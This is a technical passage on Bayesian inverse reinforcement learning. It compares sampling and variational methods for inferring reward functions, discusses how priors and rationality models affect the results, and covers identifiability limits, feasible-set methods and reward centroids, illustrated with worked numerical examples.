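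When a prior restricts rewards to a fixed range, samplers that change every reward at once have more of their proposals rejected than samplers that change one at a time. If each of 100 rewards independently has a 5% chance of leaving the range, only 0.6% of proposals stay inside it.

The arcsine prior causes the opposite problem, because its density is infinite at both ends. If the grid includes an end point, the chain always accepts a move there and never leaves. A sampler without a grid can also get stuck near an end. At a millionth of the way along the range, the prior density is 500 times as high as in the middle, so a chain at that point accepts at most one in 500 proposals to move to the middle, unless the likelihood favours the middle.

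Both problems disappear if the sampler works with an unbounded variable u, where θ = 1/(1 + exp(−u)). The density of u is the density of θ multiplied by θ(1 − θ), which accounts for how the change of variable stretches the scale. For the arcsine prior this gives √(θ(1 − θ))/π, which is finite everywhere and falls smoothly to zero at the ends. The angle φ used earlier would also work. Omitting the factor turns a Beta(a, b) prior into Beta(a − 1, b − 1). A uniform prior then becomes Beta(0, 0), which has infinite total probability, and the chain drifts towards the ends without settling.

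### Cancelling the normaliser

These samplers assume that the observer can calculate the likelihood. When the agent chooses from a continuum of trajectories, the normaliser Z(R) is an integral with no exact solution, and it does not cancel in the acceptance ratio. Double Metropolis–Hastings, which Hoegerman and Losey brought to reward learning from statistics, cancels it with an imaginary demonstration. After proposing R′, the observer runs a second sampler over trajectories to draw τ′, a demonstration that an agent with reward function R′ might have given. For one real demonstration τ, the acceptance ratio is

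[P(R′) / P(R)] × [P(τ | R′) / P(τ | R)] × [P(τ′ | R) / P(τ′ | R′)]

The second factor contains Z(R)/Z(R′) and the third contains Z(R′)/Z(R), so the normalisers cancel.

At the fork, the same proposal would move the chain from θ = 0.7 to θ = 0.5 after one choice of A. An imaginary agent with θ = 0.5 takes each exit half the time. If it takes A, the ratio is 1 and the chain moves. If it takes B, the ratio is exp(−1), so the chain moves with probability 0.37. The average probability of moving is 0.68, the same as when the observer calculates the normalisers directly.

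The observer needs a separate imaginary demonstration for each real one, but Hoegerman and Losey's printed algorithm draws only one and reuses it for all of them. The normalisers still cancel, but the chain no longer converges to the correct posterior. For example, after three choices of A at the fork, with a uniform prior and moves to neighbouring values, the chain's mean is 0.727 instead of the correct 0.784. If the code behind their simulations matches the printed algorithm, drawing separate imaginary demonstrations might make the method even more accurate.

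The second sampler starts from one of the real demonstrations and runs for a limited number of steps, so the imaginary demonstration only approximates a draw from the right distribution. In the paper's cup example, the method took 20% longer than the two approximations of Z for the same number of steps.

### Starting from Q-values

Double Metropolis–Hastings deals with the normaliser but not with repeated planning. To avoid planning, researchers turned the calculation round. Finding Q-values from rewards means solving the Bellman equation, but finding rewards from Q-values takes only one step:

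R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

ValueWalk, the method in *Walking the Values*, is an MCMC sampler that proposes Q-values. It uses them directly in the Boltzmann likelihood, converts them to rewards with this formula, and evaluates the prior on those rewards. Because each step is simple, ValueWalk can calculate the slope of the log posterior. This lets it use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which follows the slope to propose distant points that it is still likely to accept.

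The prior is on rewards but the sampler moves through Q-values, so the density must include another change-of-variable factor, the determinant of I − γP, where P holds the probabilities of moving from each state–action pair to the next under the optimal policy. If the agent stays in one state forever and γ is 0.9, its Q-value is ten times the reward and the factor is 0.1. If the episode ends after the action, the Q-value equals the reward and the factor is 1. Without the factor, reward functions that make the agent stay would be ten times too probable relative to those that make it leave. Bajgar and colleagues report that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. That may not hold when γ is closer to 1, since at 0.99 the same comparison would be wrong by a factor of 100.

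They compared ValueWalk with PolicyWalk on small gridworlds, using 50 demonstration steps and a separate Gaussian prior for each state with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. On the smallest grid, the two methods gave matching posteriors. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, a measure that allows for the similarity of successive samples. | Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
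|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |

With 144 states, better proposals made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and working with Q-values gave a further 24-fold gain.

For continuous states, ValueWalk places a Gaussian process prior on the rewards and samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes Q-values. On three standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft, it reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than the methods it was compared with. Each run took between 2 and 19 hours, whereas AVRIL, the fastest earlier Bayesian method, took one to five minutes.

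### Fitting a distribution instead of sampling

AVRIL is faster because it does not sample. It uses variational inference, which picks a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to bring one member as close as possible to the posterior. Chan and van der Schaar introduced it in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One neural network gives a mean and variance for each reward, and another gives a single estimate of each Q-value. Cai and Yuan (2026), in *X-KD*, write out the quantity that training maximises, a sum over observed steps of

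log P(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

Here q is the fitted distribution of the reward for that step, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from the prior. The first term favours Q-values that predict the agent's actions. The third term keeps the two networks consistent by making the reward implied by the Q-values probable under q, and λ controls how strongly it does this.

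Because the KL term is inside the sum, the prior counts once per observation. This is the mistake of multiplying finished posteriors without dividing out the extra copies of the prior. Ten choices of A at the fork multiply the objective by ten, which doesn't move its maximum, so AVRIL's fitted distribution for A is the same after ten choices as after one. Under Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, the mean would rise from 0.659 to 0.872. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes AVRIL as a way of learning a policy, with the prior keeping the implied rewards under control, and the objective suits that purpose better than measuring uncertainty.

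*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that AVRIL is sensitive to λ. In a 3 × 3 gridworld with λ = 0.2, AVRIL gave the rewards in five states standard deviations below 0.2, when they should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.5, the standard deviations were below 0.001 in eight of the nine states. With λ = 0.1, the fitted distribution was close to the prior.

QVIRL, the method that this 2026 paper proposes, fits a Gaussian to the Q-values instead of estimating each one as a single number. A neural network gives each Q-value a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space, and Q-values with nearby positions are strongly correlated. The Bellman equation then gives a distribution over rewards. The largest of several Gaussian variables is not itself Gaussian, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance. Training minimises

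−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(q ‖ prior)

where P(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability averaged over the uncertain Q-values. At the fork, if the estimate of θ is 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.28, the averaged probability of A is 0.69, compared with 0.73 if θ were certain.

In small environments, the prior now counts only once. But averaging over Q-values separately at each step treats the agent as if it drew new ones every time it acted. Suppose A is worth 0.9, the agent takes it on 88% of visits, and the observer's prior on θ is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.28. After 1,000 visits, the standard deviation of θ should be about 0.02. Minimising QVIRL's loss leaves it at about 0.19 however many visits there are, because a wide distribution can predict the same frequency of A as a narrow one.

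This flaw should matter little when the agent rarely returns to the same state, as in the paper's main test. The researchers compared both methods with ValueWalk in the 100 random gridworlds from their study of cautious planning, where each demonstration has only five steps. The first column of results shows how far, on average, probability would have to move to turn each method's posterior into ValueWalk's.

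| Method | Distance from ValueWalk | True reward inside 90% interval | Score of the apprentice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 0 | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 0.486 | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 1.704 | 52.1% | −22.2 |

The apprentice planned for the mean reward. Its score uses the same scale as before but is measured under the true reward. AVRIL did worse than random, even though the researchers chose the λ that brought it closest to ValueWalk on ten other gridworlds. All three methods had the advantage of a correct β and a Gaussian prior that matched the distribution that generated the rewards.

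QVIRL can also learn from raw images. According to the paper, no earlier Bayesian IRL method had demonstrated this. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, QVIRL scored 19.7 in *Pong* and 701 in *Space Invaders*. IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives only a single estimate of the Q-values, scored 20.0 and 740. QVIRL was much better at predicting held-out expert actions, with average log probabilities of −2.09 in *Pong* and −5.19 in *Space Invaders*, compared with −12.43 and −8.99 for IQ-Learn. There was no reference posterior for these games, so the results don't show whether QVIRL's uncertainty about the rewards is accurate.

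Designing and tuning the prior takes more work at this scale. For Atari, the researchers designed a Gaussian process prior that compares small patches of the screen, movement between frames, and overall layout, with different weights for each game. For the spacecraft and a driving simulation, they adjusted the prior's width and smoothness during training, using the same demonstrations they used to compute the posterior. In continuous environments, the weight of the prior relative to the data is also adjustable, whereas Bayes' rule would fix it.

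### What a Gaussian leaves out

A variational method can only approximate the posterior with a distribution from its chosen family, such as the Gaussians. In Bajgar and colleagues' 3 × 3 gridworld, the posterior over a dangerous obstacle's reward was strongly skewed. The goal's reward could be positive, or slightly negative if the agent went there to end the episode and escape bad rewards elsewhere. It could be negative only if other rewards were negative too, so their joint distribution had a sharp edge, which no Gaussian has.

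Posteriors with separate peaks are harder still to approximate. Variational methods usually minimise a KL divergence that heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so a Gaussian fitted this way tends to cover only one peak. For the four-state agent, it might put nearly all its probability on a reward in s₂, even though a reward in s₁ or s₃ would also fit the behaviour.

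The choice of family also restricts the prior. A Gaussian gives some probability to every reward, so the KL term is infinite if the prior rules out rewards beyond a limit. AVRIL and QVIRL with ordinary Gaussians therefore cannot use a uniform or Beta prior. AVRIL could instead fit its Gaussian to the unbounded variable u. This is harder for QVIRL, because its Gaussian describes Q-values and the limits apply to rewards. ValueWalk accepts any prior in principle, but a bounded one would bring back the problem of hard edges.

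### Rewards of language models

Researchers can treat a language model's text generation as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, or word fragment. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) adapted AVRIL to this setting. It points out a difficulty with the original method, which trains the Q-values to match a reward distribution that is still changing.

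Cai and Yuan use AVRIL to train a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. They add AVRIL's prior and consistency terms to the usual imitation objective, so that the student also learns a distribution over the teacher's rewards. The derivation uses a generic prior p. The teacher had 780 million parameters and the students 77 million and 250 million. Adding the AVRIL terms raised the smaller student's summarisation score from 13.62 to 13.81 and its translation score from 26.61 to 26.73, but its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed at 12.35%. The larger student gained 0.06 to 0.18 points on each task.

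These small gains measure the student's writing, not the accuracy of the inferred rewards. The method's Q-values would also make that accuracy hard to judge. For a Boltzmann-rational model, differences in Q-values should be proportional to differences in the log probabilities of tokens. Cai and Yuan instead make them proportional to differences in the probabilities themselves, which they call a "non-strict inversion". If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, their log probabilities differ by 8.5 but their probabilities by only 0.5. The inferred reward distribution therefore doesn't describe the rewards that would lead a Boltzmann-rational model to produce those probabilities.

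*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) audits a language model's objective in three stages. It infers a posterior over reward functions, uses the posterior's uncertainty to judge whether the posterior can be trusted, and tests whether the inferred reward is useful for training a policy. The data are pairs of outputs, one preferred to the other, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Each comparison is therefore like a visit to the fork, and the observer doesn't need to plan. A variational approximation is still necessary because the posterior has no closed form.

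The prior is a Gaussian centred on zero with the same width for every reward weight. The paper describes this as a belief that no feature matters more than any other, but whether the prior expresses that belief depends on the units of the features. If an auditor measured the length of an answer in hundreds of words instead of words, the same prior would allow length a hundred times less influence on the reward. The width is also an assumption about errors, as at the fork, because larger weights make the model's preferences more consistent. An auditor should therefore repeat the inference with other widths and units before treating a wide posterior as evidence of ambiguity.

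## What further demonstrations cannot settle

When two reward functions predict different behaviour, enough demonstrations will overrule almost any prior. The four observers at the fork nearly agreed after 30 choices of A. But if R₁ and R₂ give every possible data set D the same probability, they keep their prior odds:

P(R₁ | D) / P(R₂ | D) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

whether D holds one trajectory or a million. We can sort all the candidates into groups whose members predict the same behaviour. Demonstrations move probability between groups, but within each group the posterior keeps the proportions of the prior.

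For example, suppose the observer at the fork assumes that the agent never errs and chooses at random when the exits tie. A long run of A choices rules out θ = 0.1, 0.3 and, for practical purposes, 0.5. Both 0.7 and 0.9 predict A every time, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the prior. The mean of θ settles at 0.800 under the uniform prior, 0.835 under the arcsine prior and 0.725 under Beta(1, 3).

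### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) work out these groups for the common rationality models. They let the reward depend on the whole transition, R(s, a, s′). For a Boltzmann-rational agent with a known β, they prove that only two kinds of change to the reward leave the behaviour the same.

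The first is potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a trajectory, the agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′), discounted by γ, one step later. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The Q-values of all actions in a state therefore change by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same.

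Suppose γ is 0.9 and one state has a potential of 10, while all the others have 0. Entering that state now adds 9 to the reward, and each step spent there subtracts 1. An agent that enters and stays forever gains 9 and loses 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Someone reading the reward function would see a large reward for entering, but it has no effect on what the agent does. Adding a constant to every reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential.

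The second change moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the action's expected reward. If an action is equally likely to lead to a café or a bar, rewards of 1 for the café and 0 for the bar predict the same behaviour as 0 for the café and 1 for the bar, or 0.5 for each. An outcome that never happens can have any reward.

Scaling is not on this list because β is fixed. It returns if β is unknown, and also if the agent never errs. In the latter case the group is much larger. Two reward functions have the same optimal actions when we can find a value ψ(s) for each state such that

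expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for exactly the actions that are optimal under R₁. We can choose any values ψ, and the other actions can fall short by any amount. An infallible agent reveals which actions are best but not by how much.

These ambiguities do not matter to an apprentice that stays in the same environment. Skalse and Abate show that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution of reward between outcomes and positive scaling. An observer with unlimited data from a Boltzmann-rational agent can therefore rank every policy correctly. If the agent is infallible, the observer learns which policies are optimal but usually cannot rank the rest.

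Defining rewards on states alone, as Ramachandran and Amir do, removes much of the ambiguity. The shaping bonus depends on where an action leads, so a reward on states can include it only if every action in a state leads to the same expected potential. But this restriction is a prior that gives probability zero to any reward that depends on the agent's action. More demonstrations cannot confirm it, because shaped rewards that violate it lead to the same behaviour.

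### What a second environment adds

Demonstrations from a different environment can break up a group. Suppose the observer has inferred from the agent's choices that the action leading to the café or the bar has an expected reward of 0.5. In another town, the same action leads to the café 90% of the time, and the observer infers an expected reward of 0.7. Writing c and b for the two rewards gives

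0.5c + 0.5b = 0.5 and 0.9c + 0.1b = 0.7

so the café is worth 0.75 and the bar 0.25. More visits to the first town would never have separated them.

Comparing agents with different discount factors can expose potential shaping in the same way. The prize of 9 for entering a state and the subsequent penalty of 1 per step cancel only when γ is 0.9. For an agent with the same reward function and a γ of 0.5, entering and staying is worth an extra 8. If the observer knows both discount factors, the second agent's behaviour shows whether the reward function includes the prize and penalty. As Skalse and Abate note, Cao and colleagues showed that combining several environments reduces the ambiguity.

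A new environment, such as a second town, would add nothing if the odds of reaching the café were the same, however different its streets were elsewhere. Changing the environment can never reveal a constant added to every reward or separate β from the scale of the rewards. Skalse and Abate find that none of the standard rationality models guarantees good behaviour when an apprentice uses the inferred reward function in a new environment.

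### States the demonstrator never reaches

The ambiguity is greatest for options that the agent never had. Suppose the fork also has an exit C, worth between 0 and 1, that was never available while the observer watched. (This is not the exit C worth 0.8 in the earlier example.) The agent's choices have the same probability whatever C is worth, so if the prior treats C as independent of A, the observer's belief about C after a thousand visits is still the prior. We can therefore use the continuous distributions here without dividing them into bins.

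| Prior on C | Mean | Variance | Mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.417 |
| Arcsine | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.250 | 0.038 | 0.213 |

An apprentice now has to choose between B, worth 0.5, and C, and the demonstrations do not affect its choice. It prefers B under Beta(1, 3) and is indifferent under the uniform and arcsine priors. A slightly more optimistic prior would make it prefer C.

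The uniform and arcsine priors have the same mean, so an apprentice that plans for the mean reward makes the same choice under either. Their variances, 1/12 and 1/8 respectively, matter only if the apprentice takes risk into account. Suppose it scores each exit by its mean minus its variance, and another exit is certain to be worth 0.4. It then takes C under the uniform prior and the certain exit under the arcsine prior.

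*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* deals with a practical version of this problem, in which the demonstrator can see more than the apprentice. A demonstrator who already knows the state of the world has no reason to gather information, so the demonstrations never show the apprentice how to gather it or what the penalty for doing so is. The method uses a prior on the penalty for such exploration, infers a posterior over rewards, and then looks for the best policy given what the apprentice can see.

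The apprentice's choice can depend on that prior. In a small example, a treasure worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the other door is worth 0. The demonstrator knows which door has the treasure, but the apprentice does not. The apprentice can look first, which reduces its reward by an unknown amount c. Guessing is worth 0.5 on average, and looking is worth 1 − c. A demonstrator that never errs will never look, whatever positive value c has, so the posterior for c equals the prior. Using the five values from 0.1 to 0.9 again, an apprentice with a Beta(1, 3) prior expects c to be 0.26 and looks. With a Beta(3, 1) prior, it expects c to be 0.74 and guesses.

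The result is worse if the apprentice wrongly assumes that this demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 5. It then expects the demonstrator to look by mistake now and then, more often if the cost of looking is low, so it takes each visit without a look as evidence that the cost is high. The demonstrations contain no information about the cost, yet the apprentice's estimate, starting from Beta(1, 3), rises from 0.26 to 0.41 after five visits and 0.51 after ten, when the apprentice stops looking.

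### More data under the wrong model

If the rationality model is wrong, more demonstrations usually still concentrate the posterior on the reward functions whose predictions come closest to the observed behaviour, but these may not include the true one.

For example, an agent with θ = 0.7 and β = 10 behaves exactly like one with θ = 0.9 and β = 5. Suppose the first agent chooses A on 88 of 100 visits. An observer who starts from a uniform prior and wrongly assumes β = 5 will be 99.9% sure that A is worth 0.9, and checking the fit would not reveal the mistake. The observer would be right that A is better than B, but would wrongly prefer A to an exit known to be worth 0.8.

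Skalse and Abate give definitions that separate harmless mistakes of this kind from harmful ones. Let f be the rationality model that the observer assumes and g the one that actually produces the behaviour. Each turns a reward function into a policy. With unlimited data, the observer settles on some R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂), where R₂ is the true reward function. The assumed model f is robust to misspecification with g if:

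1. every R₁ that the observer could settle on is equivalent to R₂
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce
3. f would also lead to an equivalent reward function if it were correct
4. f and g are different.

"Equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies the same way.

A wrong β therefore doesn't change how the Boltzmann model ranks policies, because it only rescales the inferred rewards. The observer at the fork went wrong about the exit worth 0.8 because that value came from outside knowledge and was not rescaled along with the inferred rewards.

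A second definition requires the two reward functions to be within a distance ε of each other, rather than equivalent. Ordinary distance is misleading here because a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore remove the effects of potential shaping and redistribution, scale each reward function to length 1, and then measure the distance. This distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank policies the same way. A small distance also limits how much an apprentice can lose by using one reward function in place of the other.

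By these standards, the usual rationality models are robust to some mistakes but very sensitive to others. Skalse and Abate report that even a mild error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The shaping example shows why. An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 cannot tell whether the prize for entering a state is part of the reward function, and believes the prize makes no difference. If the agent's γ is really 0.89, entering and staying is worth an extra 0.91 when the potential is 10, and an extra 909 when it is 10,000.

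This is a worst case over all reward functions, including those with enormous values. A prior that limits the range of rewards also limits the potentials, which gives a Bayesian observer some protection, depending on how wide the range is and how close γ is to 1. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, but better models reduced the errors. This suggests that improving the rationality model is worthwhile even if nobody can make it perfect.

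### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, argue that behaviour alone is not enough to infer the rationality model as well as the reward function. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function.

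Any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. At the fork, an agent that takes A 88% of the time might value A at 0.9 and usually take the better exit, or value A at 0.1 and usually take the worse one. The first agent has β = 5, and the second is reversed, with β = −5. If the observer gives reversed agents a prior probability of 1% and has a uniform prior on θ, the probability that this agent is reversed stays at 1%, however long the observer watches. With a Beta(1, 3) prior on θ, it rises to 38%, because a value of 0.1 is then sixty-one times as probable as 0.9 under the prior.

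A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function together by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both. They then show that some absurd explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one available. Take any explanation of the behaviour, and run its planner on its reward function to get the policy. A few more lines of code turn that policy into one of these:

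- a perfect planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always chooses the worst option, with the negative of that reward function
- a planner that ignores rewards and outputs the policy, with a reward of zero everywhere.

The extra code is the same length however complicated the agent is, so a simplicity prior can penalise these explanations by only a fixed factor. It may even favour them over the true one.

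The first step is sound, but it depends on allowing every conceivable planner. The second holds only up to the fixed length, which depends on the programming language. The theorem shows that a simplicity prior isn't guaranteed to succeed, and that its success would depend on an arbitrary choice of language. It doesn't show that the prior must fail in practice, because an extra 20 bits would make an absurd explanation about a million times less probable.

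A reward for repeating the observed actions would make wrong predictions in a new environment if it had to be the same function of states and actions everywhere. However, we can treat all the environments as one large environment whose state includes which part the agent is in, and the argument then applies to the whole. The reversed agent doesn't need this step, because it behaves like the ordinary one in every environment.

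The argument does establish that the observer needs an assumption about planners that does not come from the behaviour. Most people would assume that agents don't systematically pursue the opposite of what they want. This rules out the reversed agent, but it does not help with subtler cases, such as whether someone who keeps gambling enjoys it or cannot stop.

One reply is to allow only known biases. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) infer preferences jointly with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that can make people change their minds as a temptation gets closer.

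A bias can show up in a person's behaviour. Suppose a person divides the value of a reward d steps away by 1 + d, and that a doughnut is worth 1 and a salad 2. The salad café is seven steps from home, and the route passes a doughnut shop after five. Another doughnut shop is four steps from home in the other direction. At home, the salad is worth 2/8 = 0.25 and the nearer doughnut 1/5 = 0.20, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the shop on the way, the doughnut is worth 1 and the salad only 2/3, so the person goes in. Someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearer shop, and someone who consistently preferred salad would have walked on to the café. The temptation model explains the whole route, while a Boltzmann observer has to treat part of it as a random error.

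This answers Armstrong and Mindermann by making an assumption, which is the only kind of answer their argument allows. It works when the list of biases includes the real one and when different biases predict different behaviour. Someone who wanted a doughnut but had never heard of the nearer shop could have taken the same walk. The observer could test that explanation by watching what the person does once they have walked past the nearer shop.

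Another approach is to learn how behaviour relates to reward from people whose rewards are known. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried learning the planner and the reward in two separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) uses ordinary supervised learning. A model trains on examples of behaviour labelled with the correct reward function, then predicts the reward for new behaviour. This method needs no explicit rationality model, and the labels supply the information that behaviour lacks.

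A trained model still has a prior, but it is less visible because it comes from the training set. If the model is trained to minimise squared error, its predictions approach the average reward among people in that set who behaved the same way. If the values of A in the set follow the Beta(1, 3) prior, the model's estimate after one choice of A will be about 0.392, the same as the sceptical observer's. For an exit that was never on offer, it will predict the training average. A prior learned this way is better than an invented one if the new person resembles the people in the training set. However, training the model, like calibrating β, requires knowing what those people wanted.

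### Reporting every compatible reward

An observer who doesn't want a prior to fill these gaps can report the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the behaviour. For exit C, the report would be "between 0 and 1".

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to several imperfect demonstrators. Instead of a rationality model, the observer specifies a limit ε on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The feasible set contains the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within its limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

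Suppose a demonstrator at the fork takes A 88% of the time. With ε = 0.1, the set contains every θ from 0.386 to 1. With ε = 0.02, it runs from 0.477 to 0.668. If A is really worth 0.9, this demonstrator loses 0.048 per visit by sometimes taking B. That loss exceeds the limit of 0.02, so the second set excludes the true value. Like β in the Bayesian model, ε is an assumption about how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal, and the observer can get it wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

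The main advantage of the feasible-set method is that it does not require demonstrators' mistakes to be random. In one experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20 × 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts, and each knew about only one shortcut. The experiment measured how much the best policy would appear to lose under the inferred reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this loss fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with the feasible-set method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with a maximum entropy method. The maximum entropy method treated ignorance of the other shortcuts as random error, so extra demonstrators repeated the same misleading evidence. The comparison did not include a Bayesian model that allowed for ignorance, which might have done better.

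The researchers also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five demonstrators, each competent with only one of five tools. They tested how often the learned model preferred the best response to a slightly flawed one. With the feasible-set method, it did so 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing.

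An apprentice still can't work out what to do from the feasible set alone. However many demonstrators there are, the set includes a constant reward, under which every policy is optimal. Kim and colleagues choose the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be poor. This rule is sensible, but like Ng and Russell's heuristic, it relies on a preference that did not come from the demonstrations.

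The apprentice could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over the whole set. This requires no probabilities, but the rewards must be limited. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* points out that feasible sets are unbounded, and that without limits every policy's worst-case loss can be infinite. The choice of limits can then determine which policy the apprentice chooses. If C is worth between 0 and 1, taking either B or C risks a loss of 0.5. If the observer allows C to be worth up to 4, taking B risks a loss of 3.5 while taking C still risks only 0.5, so the apprentice chooses C.

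### Is a centroid a uniform prior?

As a compromise, the same paper proposes using the centroid, or average, of a bounded part of the feasible set. If the demonstrator is infallible and its policy is fully known, this centroid is the posterior mean under a uniform prior on the bounded region. The likelihood is then the same for every reward function in the feasible set and zero outside it, so the posterior is uniform over the feasible part of the region.

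For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, the feasible set is a slice with no volume, so the argument needs one more step. The policy determines how much worse each action is than the best one, so only the state values are unknown. Rewards are a linear function of these values, so a uniform prior over the paper's region stays uniform along the slice, and the centroid is again the posterior mean.

The result depends on this prior, even if the observer treats it only as a mathematical tool. If an infallible agent at the fork takes A, the feasible values run from 0.5 to 1 and their centroid is 0.75. Extending the upper limit to 4 moves the centroid to 2.25. Keeping the original range but averaging with arcsine weights gives 0.818. The observer could report the feasible set without a prior, but would need one to report its centroid.

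For infallible demonstrators, the centroid, after rescaling, gives 1 to the demonstrated action and 0 to every other action in each state the demonstrator visits. This is the reward function from the first of Armstrong and Mindermann's absurd explanations. The paper proves that planning with the centroid in the original environment is also optimal for the true reward. In a new environment, the centroid favours repeating the demonstrator's actions whether or not they still serve the original purpose. The researchers tested this in a 10 × 10 grid where the arrow actions moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. The agent tried to replay the demonstrated actions, and its policy closely resembled one designed to match the demonstrator's visits and actions as well as possible.

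Estimating this centroid takes little data. If an infallible demonstrator's policy reaches 20 states, each in at least a tenth of trajectories, the paper's bound implies that 60 sufficiently long trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% probability. Once it is found, further demonstrations do not change the estimate.

Demonstrations provide no evidence about states they don't visit, so the rewards there depend on the algorithm. The algorithm for infallible demonstrators gives each action in an unvisited state a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions, which is 0.2 in the grid. This is between the rewards for copying the demonstrator and for departing from it. The algorithm for Boltzmann-rational demonstrators gives such actions the lowest reward it can assign to any action. An apprentice that needed to cross unvisited states might do so with the first algorithm but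 avoid them with the second.
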